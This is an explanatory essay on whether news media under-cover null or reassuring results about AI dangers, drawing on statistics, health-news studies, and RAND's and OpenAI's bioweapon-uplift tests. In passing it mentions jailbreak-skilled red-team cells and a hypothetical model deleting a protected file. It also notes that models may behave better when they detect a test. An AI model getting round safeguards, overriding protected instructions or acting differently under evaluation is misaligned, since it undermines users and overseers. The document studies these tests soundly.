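# Unequal coverage of reassuring and null results on AI dangers

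## Reassuring findings, null results and how coverage can be compared

Researchers who test whether artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous sometimes find a threat and sometimes find little or none. If findings of little or no threat get less attention, the public, experts and officials may come to believe the risk is greater than the evidence supports. RAND, an American research institute, has published both kinds of finding. In October 2023 it warned that chatbots might help someone plan a biological attack. In January 2024 it reported no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with a chatbot and teams without one.

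Here, a reassuring finding is any result indicating that a danger is absent, small, or smaller than an earlier result suggested. People often conflate four kinds of reassuring finding. A null result comes from a study that detects no statistically significant difference between the groups or conditions it compares. Evidence that an effect is small requires more than this, because the measurements must be precise enough to rule out a large effect. A failed replication repeats an earlier study without reproducing its result. A reinterpretation reproduces the behaviour seen in an earlier study but finds a less worrying cause for it. Any of the four could be reported under the headline "AI fears overblown", though the evidence behind them differs a great deal.

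### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Imagine a trial in which 50 people attempt a difficult task, half with the internet alone and half with the internet and a chatbot. Suppose that the chatbot really doubles the chance of success, from 10% to 20%, and that the trial happens to measure exactly those rates. (A group of 25 can't have 2.5 successes, but the fraction keeps the arithmetic simple.) The measured difference is 10 percentage points. Its standard error, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to move such a measurement, is √(0.1 × 0.9/25 + 0.2 × 0.8/25) = 0.10, or 10 points, which is as large as the difference itself.

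The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the chatbot made no difference and every other assumption of the analysis held. Here it is about 0.32, so a useless chatbot would produce a gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, in about one trial in three. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is 0.05 or lower, so this trial's result is null. The P value does not mean that the chatbot has a 32% chance of being useless. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list that reading first among 25 common mistakes, because the calculation assumes there is no effect and so cannot give the probability that this assumption is true.

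A 95% confidence interval is more useful. It is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers ran many such trials, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true effect. In the invented trial, the interval runs from about 10 points worse to 30 points better, so it includes both no effect and a quadrupling of the success rate.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a chatbot doubles people's success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 25 people in each group has about 17% power, or about 9% with Fisher's exact test, a stricter method that suits small groups. At least five out of six such trials would fail to detect this effect. To reach the customary 80% power, the organisers would need about 200 people in each group.

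Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, compared laboratory novices with and without large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and found no significant difference on their main measure. But their interval for the ratio of the LLM group's success rate to the other group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

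Specialists misread null results in their own papers, so reporters probably do too. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding of their own. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as a sign that there was no effect, while 4% to 8% explicitly said the study might have missed a real one. The 76% to 85% estimate includes soft wording, such as calling two groups "similar", which a stricter coder might have let pass. Between 54% and 62% stated outright that the effect was absent among people in general.

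The usual way to show that a danger is small is an equivalence test, which Halsey (2025) describes in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. His invented example compares the heart rate of red deer while walking and while rutting, with 10 beats a minute as the smallest difference that matters. In one version, the confidence interval falls entirely within 10 beats either side of zero, so the researcher may conclude that any difference is too small to matter. In another, the interval extends beyond that range and the data are inconclusive. An ordinary significance test gives the same P value, 0.245, in both versions, so a reader who learns only that the difference "was not significant" cannot tell which of the two happened.

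Failed replications mislead in a different way, because two sound studies of the same real effect can disagree about whether it is significant. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two such studies each have 80% power, the chance that one reaches significance and the other does not is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. About a third of such pairs would therefore appear to contradict each other. They also describe two trials that measure exactly the same benefit but get P values of 0.13 and 0.003, only because one trial was more precise. How much a failed replication should weaken an alarming result depends on the power of the repeat and on how far apart the two estimates are.

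When a finding is reinterpreted, the original observation still holds. Suppose a model deletes a file that its instructions protect, and a second team runs the same test, sees the same deletion and traces it to a contradictory line in the instructions. The first team's report is still accurate, but the forecast of what the model will do elsewhere changes. *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026), an opinion essay from the Internet Governance Project, claims that signs of machine autonomy disappear in this way once experimenters disclose their instructions. The essay contains no worked case, so it is best treated as a conjecture to check against particular tests.

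### Counting the coverage

The coverage ratio is the average number of news reports per alarming study divided by the average number per reassuring study. If two alarming studies got 30 and 10 reports and two reassuring ones got 6 and 2, the averages are 20 and 4, so the ratio is 5. A ratio of 1 means both kinds of study got the same average coverage.

Choosing studies for a fair comparison of coverage is difficult. They must address the same question, since editors may care more about hacking than about essay-writing. They should be of similar quality, because reporters are right to pass over weak studies. They should also have had similar publicity, because a finding announced with a press release and an interview with a famous chief executive will get more coverage than one a small team posts without promotion, whatever the two found. Timing is the hardest condition to meet. An election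 or a product launch can increase coverage of any related study, and the reassuring study usually comes second, as a check on the alarming one. Any second study is less new than the first, so if the two appear months apart, a difference in coverage could come from the order of publication or the direction of the result.

The ratio also counts only published studies, so it leaves out the "file drawer" of results that researchers obtained but never published, often because they were null. Selection can also favor reassuring results. Greenland and colleagues point out that research paid for by people with a stake in finding nothing reports non-significance more often than other research, and companies that sell AI models have such a stake in some of the dangers they test for. Searches also miss stories that exist. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos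 (2025) tried to download 178,172 articles from news sites in six countries but got only 31,252 because of missing pages and paywalls.

Searches up to December 2026 found no systematic count of AI news by direction of result, though several teams have counted something similar. Allaham and colleagues sorted articles by type of risk, country and the outlet's politics, but they first kept only articles that described negative impacts of AI, which excluded most reassuring findings. Zhang (2025), in *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers*, came closest in method. Using some 21,000 papers on language technology, he divided the average number of media mentions for papers on a topic by the average for all papers. His "media" includes Twitter, Facebook and Reddit as well as news. Someone could calculate the same ratio by direction of result by labelling these papers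 as alarming or reassuring.

### Why coverage might be uneven

If there is a gap in coverage, it could be because reporters prefer alarming findings, because null results carry less information, or because null results go out of date faster. These explanations can all be partly true, but they are worth distinguishing because each predicts something different about the cases.

If reporters prefer alarming findings, they should cover alarming studies more than reassuring ones of equal quality, publicity and timing. The Internet Governance Project's essayist assumes they do, writing that a finding that AI models are ordinary computing infrastructure "would not get on to the front page of the Wall Street Journal". Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to classify 12,924 articles from twelve news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East.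 North American coverage of AI leaned towards caution much more than coverage elsewhere. But the estimated chance that a North American article about AI was negative in tone was 33.1%, against 40.8% for articles that came up in the same search and were not about AI. North American reporters appear to favour bad news in general, and to cover AI somewhat less negatively than other subjects. A general preference for bad news would still be enough to favour an alarming study over a reassuring one, and tone across whole articles is an indirect measure of which studies editors pick. The sample also ends in September 2024. Older research, most of which predates the boom in chatbots, points the other way. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* includes a Canadian report that found technology news "techno-optimistic" and short of critical voices.

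The case that null results carry less information rests partly on arithmetic. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output, and asks how much one result should change a reasonable person's beliefs. Suppose an evaluator is testing one of two models, one of which produces harmful output twice as often as the other, and starts with even odds on which one it is. The evaluator runs 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark. Kaur's formulas then give the following results.

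| Harm rate of the worse model | Chance that it is the worse model, after no harmful outputs | Chance that it is the worse model, after one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |

When harm is common, a clean test is strong evidence, and even a single failure is reassuring because the worse model should have failed about five times. When harm is rare, a clean test provides almost no evidence, while a single failure provides a good deal. Larger tests help only up to a point. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that the model is the worse one if the harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000. All this assumes that trials are independent and that the model does not behave better when it detects a test. On this reasoning, an editor can defensibly ignore a clean test for a rare catastrophe, but not one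 for an everyday harm.

Some statisticians argue that null results are more informative than significant ones. Abadie (2018), in *On Statistical Non-Significance*, shows that in large samples a significant result barely changes the beliefs of someone who already expected some effect, while a non-significant one changes them drastically. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) calculates that in a field where only one in ten tested hypotheses is true and power is 35%, a null result is right 93% of the time and a significant one only 44%. But a hypothesis in that field already has a 90% chance of being false before any study, and a null result raises that only to 93%, whereas a significant result raises the chance of a real effect from 10% to 44%. The two arguments are consistent if results are judged by how surprising they are. By that measure, a precise null result is news when most experts expected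 the danger, but not when few believed in it.

Experiments on economists suggest that a reassuring study can get less attention than an alarming one even when it is just as large and precise. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024) asked researchers to judge studies that differed only in whether the result was null. The researchers rated the null versions as less important, lower in quality, less publishable and less precisely estimated, although sample size and precision were the same. PhD students and journal editors marked them down by similar amounts. The participants were economists judging economics, and reporters may behave differently, but researchers already penalize null results before reporters cover them.

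The remaining explanation is that reassuring findings go out of date, which matters more in AI than in most fields. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it can do no better. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which succeeded at 5% of one set of software-security tasks. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it succeeded at 71% on the first attempt and at all of them with several attempts. The reassuring figure therefore went out of date without a new model. New models can also make findings out of date. Hong and colleagues ran their trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and two of the three companies whose models they used released newer ones before it ended. A finding that a model has an ability stays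 relevant for longer, because later models seldom lose that ability.

If reassuring findings get less coverage because they go out of date sooner, both kinds of study should get similar coverage in the first days. The gap should open months later, as writers keep citing the alarming study and drop the reassuring one. A preference for alarming findings would produce a gap immediately. Alarming findings about a model's behaviour, rather than its abilities, can also go out of date, because a developer may train the behaviour away in the next version.

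## Health news: earlier measurements of how studies finding no risk are reported

Nobody seems to have counted AI news stories by whether the research they report found a risk, but medical researchers began doing this for health news more than thirty years ago. Their closest approach to a controlled comparison came about by accident, when *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, printed two studies of radiation and cancer back to back on 20 March 1991, only one of which found a risk. Koren and Klein (1991), in *Bias against negative studies in newspaper reports of medical research*, compared newspaper coverage of the two studies.

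The alarming study concerned a nuclear research centre in Tennessee. For *Mortality among workers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (1991), the epidemiologist Steve Wing and his colleagues traced 8,318 white men who had joined the laboratory between 1943 and 1972. By 1984, 1,524 of them had died. Leukaemia deaths were 63% above the rate for white American men, although that figure rests on only 28 deaths. Cancer deaths rose by about 5% for every 10 millisieverts of radiation, once the researchers allowed 20 years for an effect to appear. (The median worker had received 1.4 millisieverts in total.)

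The reassuring study was *Cancer in populations living near nuclear facilities* (1991), in which Seymour Jablon and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute compared 107 counties that contained or adjoined a nuclear facility with 292 similar counties. The counties near nuclear facilities had more than 900,000 cancer deaths between 1950 and 1984, and their death rates from leukaemia and other cancers were no higher than those in the comparison counties. The relative risk of death from childhood leukaemia was 1.08 before the plants started up and 1.03 afterwards, where 1 means no difference.

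Koren and Klein searched databases holding the full text of 168 North American daily newspapers for the week after publication. Seventeen of them ran a total of 19 reports on the studies. Nine reports covered only the alarming study, ten covered both, and none covered only the reassuring one, so the alarming study appeared in 1.9 times as many reports. Reports that covered both gave the alarming study an average of 354 words and the reassuring one 192 (P = 0.04). Koren and Klein also scored the quality of the reporting, which averaged 10.1 for the alarming study and 5.9 for the reassuring one (P = 0.02).

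These numbers are small. If the nine editors who ran only one study had chosen it by tossing a coin, all nine would have picked the alarming one about once in 500 times. That would be strong evidence of a preference if each report were a separate decision, but newspapers often print the same agency story, so the 19 reports may represent fewer than 19 decisions. The Roanoke Times' *Radiation Linked to Worker Deaths* (1991), for example, was an Associated Press story. Its headline mentioned only the workers, so people who read no further learned only the alarming result. The reassuring result came in the second paragraph and again further down, and took up three of the eleven paragraphs. The story also reported that the Oak Ridge men were 21% less likely than the general public to die of cancer.

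### Was it a fair pair?

The two studies appeared in the same journal on the same date and covered the same broad subject, but they addressed different questions. Laboratory workers handle radioactive material, whereas a British atomic energy official told the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine* for *Cancer Clusters* (1990) that someone living a few kilometres from a typical British nuclear power station would receive less than 2% of the natural background dose. Both results could be true, and an editor might reasonably find one more interesting.

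The reassuring result was also not new. Jablon, Hrubec and colleagues (1990) had published the survey as a government report of the same title, dated July 1990. The US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, announced the findings on 14 September, and the magazine Reason covered them in *Risk-free Radiation*. By March 1991 editors were choosing between a new finding and one that had been public for six months. Koren and Klein's one-week search also left out any newspaper reports from the previous autumn, so the ratio of 1.9 may overstate the difference in total coverage.

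The alarming study was also the more surprising of the two. Earlier research on the same workers, up to 1977, had found no link between radiation and cancer deaths, and the new estimate of the danger was ten times higher than the one from survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. The survey of counties was the latest of many investigations that had found no connection between nuclear plants and cancer among their neighbours. If surprising results are more newsworthy, the study of workers deserved the headline. But reporters should also have been cautious about it, because a result that conflicts with so much earlier evidence is more likely to be wrong, and Wing's team warned of possible errors in measuring both doses and cancers.

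Koren and Klein thus have good evidence that newspapers gave the reassuring study less space that week, but much weaker evidence that they did so because it was reassuring.

The reassuring 1991 survey did not settle its question either, so the newspapers that neglected it were not withholding an established fact. The survey used county averages, which could hide a danger confined to the streets around a plant. "No study can prove the absence of an effect," John Boice, one of the survey's authors, said in the National Cancer Institute's account of the work. Researchers at Harvard have since reported higher cancer mortality in counties closer to nuclear plants, with about 115,000 deaths over eighteen years associated with proximity. That figure comes from van Evert (2026), *Nuclear power plants related to 115,000 cancer deaths in USA*, an article for an anti-nuclear campaign group. The association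 does not show that the plants caused the deaths.

### Five years of hormone therapy

Examining a whole body of research avoids relying on one pair of studies that may be unusual. In *Media coverage of women's health issues*, Whiteman, Cui and colleagues (2001) did this for research on a possible link between breast cancer and hormone replacement therapy, a treatment for menopause symptoms. They searched Medline, a database of medical papers, and found 32 publications on the question from January 1995 to June 2000. Twenty concluded that the treatment increased the risk, and twelve found no evidence that it did.

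They then collected reports from newspapers, magazines, television and radio, which cited these publications 203 times. The alarming publications made up 62.5% of the research but received 82% of the citations, and the reassuring ones received the other 18%. On average, each alarming publication received about eight citations and each reassuring one about three, a coverage ratio of about 2.7.

Nearly half of the publications got no citations, so the count comes from about 17 papers. A few famous papers could account for much of the gap, and a paper may be famous for its large sample or prestigious journal as well as for an alarming result. The raw percentages don't adjust for that. But five years of coverage in several kinds of media is a much broader base than 19 newspaper reports, and the gap is in the same direction.

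Later evidence suggests that both groups of publications were partly right. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, women who took oestrogen with progestin had a higher risk of breast cancer than women who took a placebo, but women who took oestrogen alone did not, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. Studies that mixed the two treatments could easily have produced conflicting results. Reporters who passed over the reassuring papers may therefore have missed a sign that the risk depended on which treatment a woman took.

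### Press officers and journalists

Neither count shows whether the gap begins with reporters or with the journals' press offices, which choose the papers to promote before reporters see them. Bartlett, Sterne and Egger (2002), in *What is newsworthy?*, examined both stages for all 1,193 original research articles published in 1999 and 2000 by two leading British medical journals, the *Lancet* and the *BMJ*. They classified each article as good, bad or neutral news without knowing whether the press had covered it. A finding that jogging lowers mortality counted as good news, and a finding that babies who sleep on a sofa with a parent are more likely to die suddenly counted as bad.

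The journals issued press releases about 517 of the articles. Two newspapers, the *Times* and the *Sun*, reported on 81 of these. In this sample, good and bad news were equally likely to get a press release, but the newspapers were more likely to report bad news, with an odds ratio of 1.74 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.83). If 6 in 100 good-news articles got into the newspapers, for example, about 10 in 100 bad-news articles would, and the interval would allow anything from just over 6 to about 15.

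One of the neglected articles, which the journal had promoted, was a reassuring study that found no association between ultrasound scans in pregnancy and childhood leukaemia. The newspapers did report that cockpit crews had a higher risk of one form of leukaemia. Fallowfield (2002), a cancer researcher who replied in the *BMJ*, found the overall result "unsurprising but disappointing" and similar to her own experience with television and radio.

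The two newspapers belonged to the same company, and Bartlett and colleagues searched only the Friday and Saturday editions, when stories from the two journals usually appeared. Bartlett and colleagues also suggest that press officers might have chosen articles they thought would appeal to the public. If so, the press officers misjudged public taste, since they did not favour bad news. A count of press releases would also miss differences in how dramatically the releases present findings.

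Some bad news in the sample reported the apparent lack of a hoped-for benefit rather than a danger, as in the *Times* headline "Breast screening a waste of time". A reassuring finding could also make the papers when it concerned something millions of readers were doing. The *Sun*, for example, told women who take the contraceptive pill that there were "no long-term risks".

Research on treatments helps to distinguish a preference for bad news from a preference for effects of any kind. *Cancer Trials With Positive Results Get More Media Play* (Kosko, 2017) describes an international analysis of how the general press covered randomised trials of cancer treatments. Trials in which the treatment worked got more attention, although their results were good news. Reporters therefore seem to favour both findings of an effect and findings of harm. These preferences give a study that detects a danger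 two advantages over one that finds none. We cannot tell from the comparisons of radiation and hormone studies how much each preference contributed, because in those studies the effect was also the bad news.

Bartlett and colleagues found that newspaper coverage depended more strongly on a study's design than on whether its news was good or bad. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, were much less likely to reach the newspapers than observational studies (odds ratio 0.15), even though trials are usually the better evidence. Press offices had not caused this, since they were more likely to promote trials than many other kinds of research. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that readers relate more easily to a danger in daily life than to a better cure rate for a particular disease. A trial that found no danger could therefore get less coverage because of its design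 as well as its result.

Novelty might still explain some of these gaps, since a study that finds no link often follows one that found a link. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that newspapers covered 53 of 231 initial studies that linked a biomarker or risk factor to a disease, and none of the 174 initial studies that found no link. All 405 were the first studies of their question in the data, so order of publication cannot explain why newspapers did not cover the null ones, though the prestige of the journals might explain part of it. Only four newspaper articles told readers when later research had refuted a finding the press had covered.

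### Applying the health counts to AI

Most of these gaps appeared quickly. Koren and Klein searched one week of newspapers, Bartlett and colleagues the weekend editions of the week of publication, and Dumas-Mallet and colleagues the month after each study. Medical findings do not go out of date in a month, so health reporters must have passed over reassuring studies for some other reason, such as a preference for alarming findings or a view that null results are uninformative. The same explanations would fit an AI case where the gap is just as wide in the first week.

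The size of the gap is harder to apply to AI. The ratios of 1.9 and 2.7 come from two medical subjects in the 1990s, and in both cases the alarming and reassuring studies had passed through similar channels. The same journal published both studies that Koren and Klein compared. AI findings reach reporters as company reports, think-tank papers, unreviewed preprints and blog posts. When a company's long report gets more coverage than a short post that disputes it, reporters may be responding to the quality of the work or the company's name.

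Publicity for AI research also works differently. The *Lancet* and the *BMJ* promoted good and bad news evenly, perhaps because a general medical journal gains little from either. An AI company promotes research on its own products, and a campaign group promotes research that supports its cause. Reporters might reasonably discount a reassuring finding from an interested party, as they had reason to do with the tobacco industry's research on passive smoking. Bartlett and colleagues found no newspaper report on any of the 676 articles that lacked a press release, and an independent researcher who posts a reassuring follow-up without a press officer may have a similarly poor chance of coverage.

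The greatest difference between health news and AI news is how fast the subject changes. Radiation had the same effects in 1991 as in 1950, so Wing's team could wait decades for a pattern to appear. Whiteman and colleagues could sensibly add up five years of reports because the question stayed much the same throughout, whereas a five-year count of AI news would combine findings about models that differ enormously in ability. A sound study of ultrasound scans that an editor ignored in 2000 would still have been useful to parents years later, but an editor who ignores a sound test of an AI model may only be missing a fact about a product that people are about to stop using.

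## RAND and OpenAI, 2023 to 2024: two tests of chatbots and biological attack planning

RAND's two reports on chatbots and biological attacks are a closer match than the two radiation studies that Koren and Klein compared, which appeared in the same journal on the same date but asked different questions. The same three researchers wrote both RAND reports, on the same question and from the same project, and RAND published them just over three months apart. The comparison is close to a natural experiment, although the reports differed in date as well as finding.

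### The interim report, October 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023) described early results from a red-team exercise, in which researchers played the part of attackers and asked several large language models for help with invented attacks. The models produced no explicit instructions for making a weapon, but they did produce text about possible agents and, in one case, a cover story for obtaining a dangerous bacterium. The researchers concluded that such guidance could help someone plan an attack.

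At that stage the researchers had not compared the attackers with anyone who lacked a chatbot. The chats proved that a model would produce alarming text, but a person with a search engine might have found the same things. The chats therefore could not prove uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with a baseline such as internet search alone. The researchers knew this, and in the summary on RAND's website, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces, they left the effect on real operations to future research.

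RAND led its newsletter with the report the next day. The editors wrote in *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) that models could produce "concerning outputs", and in the next sentence that it "remains to be seen" whether this was a new level of threat beyond the harmful information already online.

### The final report, January 2024

RAND published the missing comparison on 25 January 2024. The report, again by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, kept the title *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* but had a different subtitle, *Results of a Red-Team Study*. In the exercise, 15 three-person cells each had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four scenarios, such as one about a doomsday cult.

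The main experiment used twelve of the cells. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, a second also had a chatbot labelled LLM A, and a third also had a different chatbot, LLM B, instead. The researchers assigned the tools at random and did not name the models.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met for two days to discuss their disagreements and then gave final scores. The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). Because an attack needs both parts to work, a plan with 5 for one and 1 for the other gets 2.2 instead of the ordinary average of 3.

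| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher on average than cells with only the internet (P = 0.87), and cells with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (P = 0.25). Taken together, the cells with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than those with only the internet (P = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest "satisfactory" score.

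The comparison is small, with four cells against eight. The scores in the table imply a standard error of about 0.46 points for the combined difference, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. A 0.8-point gain would have raised the average internet-only score by more than a fifth. For LLM A alone, the interval runs from about 1.8 points worse to 2 points better.

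Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about one point, and that they would need a sample ten times as large to detect a change of 0.22. But a measured gap has to reach about one point to count as significant, so if a chatbot really improved plans by one point, the study would miss the improvement about half the time. The real improvement would have to be about 1.4 points for the study to have the customary 80% power.

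Results from three extra cells, all given a chatbot in scenario 3, suggest that the people mattered more than the tools. Two of these cells had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots, and they wrote the worst and third-worst plans of the fifteen. The third cell, whose members were skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, wrote the best plan, which scored 5.24, but did so mainly by reading scientific papers closely. Only four experts scored that plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

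Safeguards also affected the result. LLM A rejected many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The experiment therefore measured how much chatbots with safeguards helped people in the summer of 2023. The researchers did not test models without safeguards.

The final report did not strictly contradict the interim one. The alarming text was real, but the final report interpreted it as less worrying and added a null result. It includes excerpts from chats in August and September 2023, before the interim report came out, on the same subjects that had caused the alarm. Mouton and colleagues call these responses "unfortunate outputs" and judge that they generally mirror what is already on the internet. They found none that gave the chatbot cells a meaningful advantage.

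### Who covered the two reports

The interim report was in the news within days. Searches found coverage in eight outlets, and every headline the searches captured was alarming. *Report warns AI could usher in a new era of bioweapons*, in Fast Company Middle East, suggested that RAND's warning "might be the most disturbing of all" those about AI. The article included RAND's caveat that it was an open question whether chatbots posed a new level of threat, but only in the eighth of its eleven paragraphs. Gizmodo quoted the same caveat. *How AI Could Help Plan and Execute a Biological Attack* (Fischer-Lauder, 2023) appeared in the magazine Impakter on 20 October. The IET, a British engineering institution, ran a news item with a headline claiming that AIs could help plan biological attacks. The technology site TechRound repeated a story from the Guardian, and Decrypt and Dark Reading also covered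 the report.

The searches found only one news story about the final report, by DailyAI (2024), a site that specialises in AI. They found no follow-up in the Guardian or the other seven outlets, but they were not exhaustive and may have missed stories. Members of online forums about AI risk discussed the report, and in March the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an analysis by Walsh (2024).

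On this count, the alarming interim report got eight times as many news stories as the reassuring final one. RAND's publicity does not explain the gap, because the institute issued a press release for each report and made each the lead item in its newsletter. The strength of the evidence does not explain it either, because the final report had random assignment, a comparison group and scored plans, while the interim report had only conversations. The result had not had time to go out of date, since the gap appeared as soon as RAND published the final report.

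Novelty and timing probably explain part of the gap in coverage. The interim report came first, and two weeks later President Biden issued an executive order requiring AI companies to test whether their most advanced systems could help produce biological weapons. Editors might have seen the final report as an update to an old story. The gap is also consistent with a preference for bad news, and with the preference for findings of an effect that researchers have seen in coverage of cancer trials. One pair of reports is not enough to separate these explanations.

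The one news story the searches found was, if anything, too reassuring. DailyAI wrote that the final report confirmed the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had dismissed the interim report. LeCun's main objection was that an attacker would still have to do the hard laboratory work. RAND's cells only wrote plans, so their results could not show whether he was right about that.

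### How RAND worded the result

RAND had already claimed more than its evidence supported. It titled its press release "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND's newsletter item on the final report, said that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". Another RAND summary was more careful, saying only that the models "did not measurably change the risk".

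Mouton and colleagues wrote in their report that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They tested two models and found no significant difference in the quality of written plans, but their experiment would often have missed a one-point improvement. Walsh quotes the press release's claim that the models do not increase the risk of an attack and calls it a possible overstatement, because the researchers studied only the ability to write a plan.

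The researchers are partly responsible for the stronger wording. One of their key findings is that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" what the models can assist with. A non-significant difference cannot establish this. Their other evidence is the chat logs and the fact that no cell wrote a satisfactory plan. But the poor plans are ambiguous evidence, because if the task was too hard for any team in the time available, even a useful chatbot might not have made a measurable difference. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the cells may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, and that the design may have prevented anyone from producing a viable plan. Either flaw could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous.

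Walsh adds that plans with equal scores may have failed for different reasons, and that comparing those reasons could show where safeguards would help most. He also criticises the decision not to name the models. Without the names, other researchers cannot tell which kinds of chatbot the finding covers or check whether the same model would give the same result again.

### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

Six days after RAND's final report, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reported an experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Researchers randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet and GPT-4, then the company's most powerful model. The biologists given GPT-4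 used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version with its safeguards. Participants had five hours to research five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of ten. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The researchers found no clear differences in innovation, time taken or how difficult participants found the tasks. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the differences was statistically significant.

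A dispute centred on OpenAI's use of the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Researchers who run many tests are likely to get some "significant" results by luck. OpenAI's study had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, which makes 50 possible tests. If GPT-4 had no effect at all and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 0.05 threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With the correction for 50 tests, each result would need a P value below 0.05/50, or 0.001. This protects against false alarms, but it also makes real effects much harder to detect.

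OpenAI's researchers noted in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if they had tested only total accuracy, because they would not have needed to correct for multiple comparisons.

The footnote also allows a rough estimate of what the study could detect. Each half of the expert group had 25 people. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88, that gain would pass OpenAI's uncorrected test only with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of about 1.9 points or less in the experts' scores. The table assumes 1.8 points.

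| Threshold for significance | Real gain that the study would detect 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a real gain of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no correction) | 1.3 points | About 50% |
| 0.001 (corrected for 50 tests) | 2.1 points | About 7% |

If GPT-4 really improved experts' accuracy by 0.88 points, the corrected test would fail to detect the improvement about thirteen times out of fourteen. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge in general terms that their sample allowed them to detect only very large effects.

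On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' gain runs from about −0.1 to 1.9 points. It includes zero, although the uncorrected result was significant, because OpenAI tested only for improvement and the interval allows for error in both directions. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, but "at most" is hard to justify when the data are compatible with a gain of nearly two points on a ten-point scale.

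### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that the study should worry people. He thought the correction was inappropriate because it suits researchers who try many comparisons without knowing what they are looking for, whereas OpenAI's researchers had one obvious question from the start, whether the model makes people more accurate. A single test of that question would have given a significant result. Marcus guessed that the mistake was accidental.

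He also pointed to the number of people who scored at least 8 out of 10, OpenAI's chosen sign of concern. On all five tasks, more experts reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. On one task, 4 of 25 experts reached the threshold with the model and 1 of 25 without it. He considered even a small effect serious, because one malicious expert who succeeds could cause a catastrophe.

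Marcus is right that OpenAI had a natural main question and that the study could not show the model to be safe. His other figures are weaker than they look. The same experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If random assignment put slightly better researchers in the GPT-4 half, that half would tend to lead on every task. And if the model made no difference, a split of at least 4 to 1 in its favour would still occur about one time in six.

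The uncorrected result was also fairly weak. OpenAI's researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only improvement and so reaches statistical significance more easily than the usual two-sided test. They also did not publicly commit in advance to total accuracy as the main measure. Marcus sensibly asked for a larger group of experts and a single test that the researchers commit to beforehand.

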